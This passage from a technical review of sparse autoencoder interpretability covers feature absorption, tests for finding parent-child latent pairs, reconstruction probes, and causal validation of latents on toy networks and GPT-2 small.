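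Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's combined score, and avoiding spurious concept removal and targeted probe perturbation. Apart from reconstruction, the most reliable score was the larger version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. Even this score distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. Chanin did not audit the absorption score, the best-known measure of parent-child mixing, because it detects one specific fault.

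### Finding parent-child pairs

The hierarchy is known for first letters, but for most latents researchers first have to find out which ones are parent and child. One measure they use is activation coverage, the share of the supposed child's inputs on which the supposed parent is also active. A closely related measure, masked cosine similarity, is the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations on the inputs where the child is active. If every activation above zero is replaced by 1, masked cosine similarity equals the square root of the coverage, so the two measures then rank pairs in the same order.

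The following invented activations show how coverage can go wrong:

| Text about | Animal latent | Dog latent | Cat latent | Time latent | Politics latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a horse | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a dog | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| another dog | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a cat | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| this morning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| an election | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| a senator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 |

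The animal latent covers none of the texts about dogs, because the dog latent has absorbed "animal", so the test misses the true pair of animal and dog. The time latent covers both political texts, so the test wrongly accepts time and politics as a pair. Using the actual activations doesn't help, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on a latent's overall strength, and the masked cosine similarity of the time and politics latents is 0.98. The animal latent also covers the text about a cat, but it is only a fifth as strong there as on the text about a horse, perhaps because the cat latent supplies most of the animal direction. Full coverage therefore doesn't show that two features are separate.

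Cao and colleagues found false pairs like the second one in several kinds of autoencoder. The linear probe they use to exclude such pairs gives a reconstruction score. If d* is the direction of the probe for the child, and d_p and d_c are the decoder directions of parent and child, the score is

min(d*·d_c, d*·d_p).

In their experiments, a pair passed this reconstruction test if both latents were among the five whose decoder directions were most similar to d*.

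The reconstruction test does not replace coverage. For a latent that responds to "Monday", the probe matched a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" better than the general time latent. Only coverage identified the time latent as the parent. But requiring a pair to pass both tests can only remove pairs, so the combined test still misses every child that has fully absorbed its parent.

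The reconstruction test may also reject a well-separated pair, depending on the probe. Suppose the parent and child directions are at right angles, 20% of inputs contain only the parent, and 5% contain both. A probe based on the difference between average activations contains both directions, which gives a score of 0.62. A probe that reads the child exactly can use the child's direction alone, which gives a score of zero.

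The child's own encoder direction might seem a simpler choice than a separate probe. Cao and colleagues rule it out with a derivation. Let k be the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions. If k is small, they find that training leads to a child encoder direction of approximately

e_c ≈ d_c − k·d_p.

Its dot product with the parent's decoder direction is k − k = 0, so nearly every pair, real or not, would score about zero.

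The derivation has a gap, because its starting condition fixes only each encoder's dot product with the child's concept, not the whole encoder vector. But there is a simpler reason to expect the result. A text that contains only the parent has an activation vector along d_p, and the child latent should stay inactive on it. If the encoder has no bias, this requires e_c·d_p to be zero or less.

### Causal checks

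A latent's decoder direction can match a feature almost perfectly even if the latent never responds to that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this with a toy network that represented 22 features well in eight dimensions. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on this network and matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity, counting a similarity of 0.90 or more as a success. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times.

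In a good autoencoder (k = 4), all 22 features had a matching latent, but two of those latents (9%) never activated for their feature. In a worse one (k = 13), three of the 18 matched latents (17%) never activated for theirs. Bal's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 closest latents never activated. That figure overstates the problem, because Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having reached the 0.90 threshold.

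Both failures in the good autoencoder occurred because the toy network represented two features with opposite directions, and the autoencoder used one latent for both. Absolute cosine similarity ignores the sign, so the latent scored above 0.999 for both features. But latents can't have negative activations, so it activated for only one of them. Setting its activation to zero had no effect on the other feature, since the activation was already zero when that feature was present. Forcing the activation to a negative value did produce that feature, with very little effect on the rest, so a latent that is useless for monitoring a feature can still work for editing it.

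Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never activated for its concept. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. With so few matches, the experiment provides little evidence about how common the problem is.

Absorption causes a similar failure, but Bal's procedure would not detect it. An "animal" latent that fails to activate on "dog" still activates when "animal" occurs alone, so the failure appears only on inputs that also contain the child. Researchers therefore have to test a parent latent separately on texts about each of its children.

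The usual measure of side effects can also hide mixing. Bal divides the change in the intended feature by the average change in all the others. Suppose a dog latent contains the whole animal direction, and removing it lowers both "dog" and "animal" by 1 but leaves the other 30 of 32 features unchanged. The average side effect is 1/31, so the ratio is 31, and the edit looks highly specific even though it has removed the parent completely. To test whether a child can be edited without changing its parent, researchers need to report the parent's change separately.
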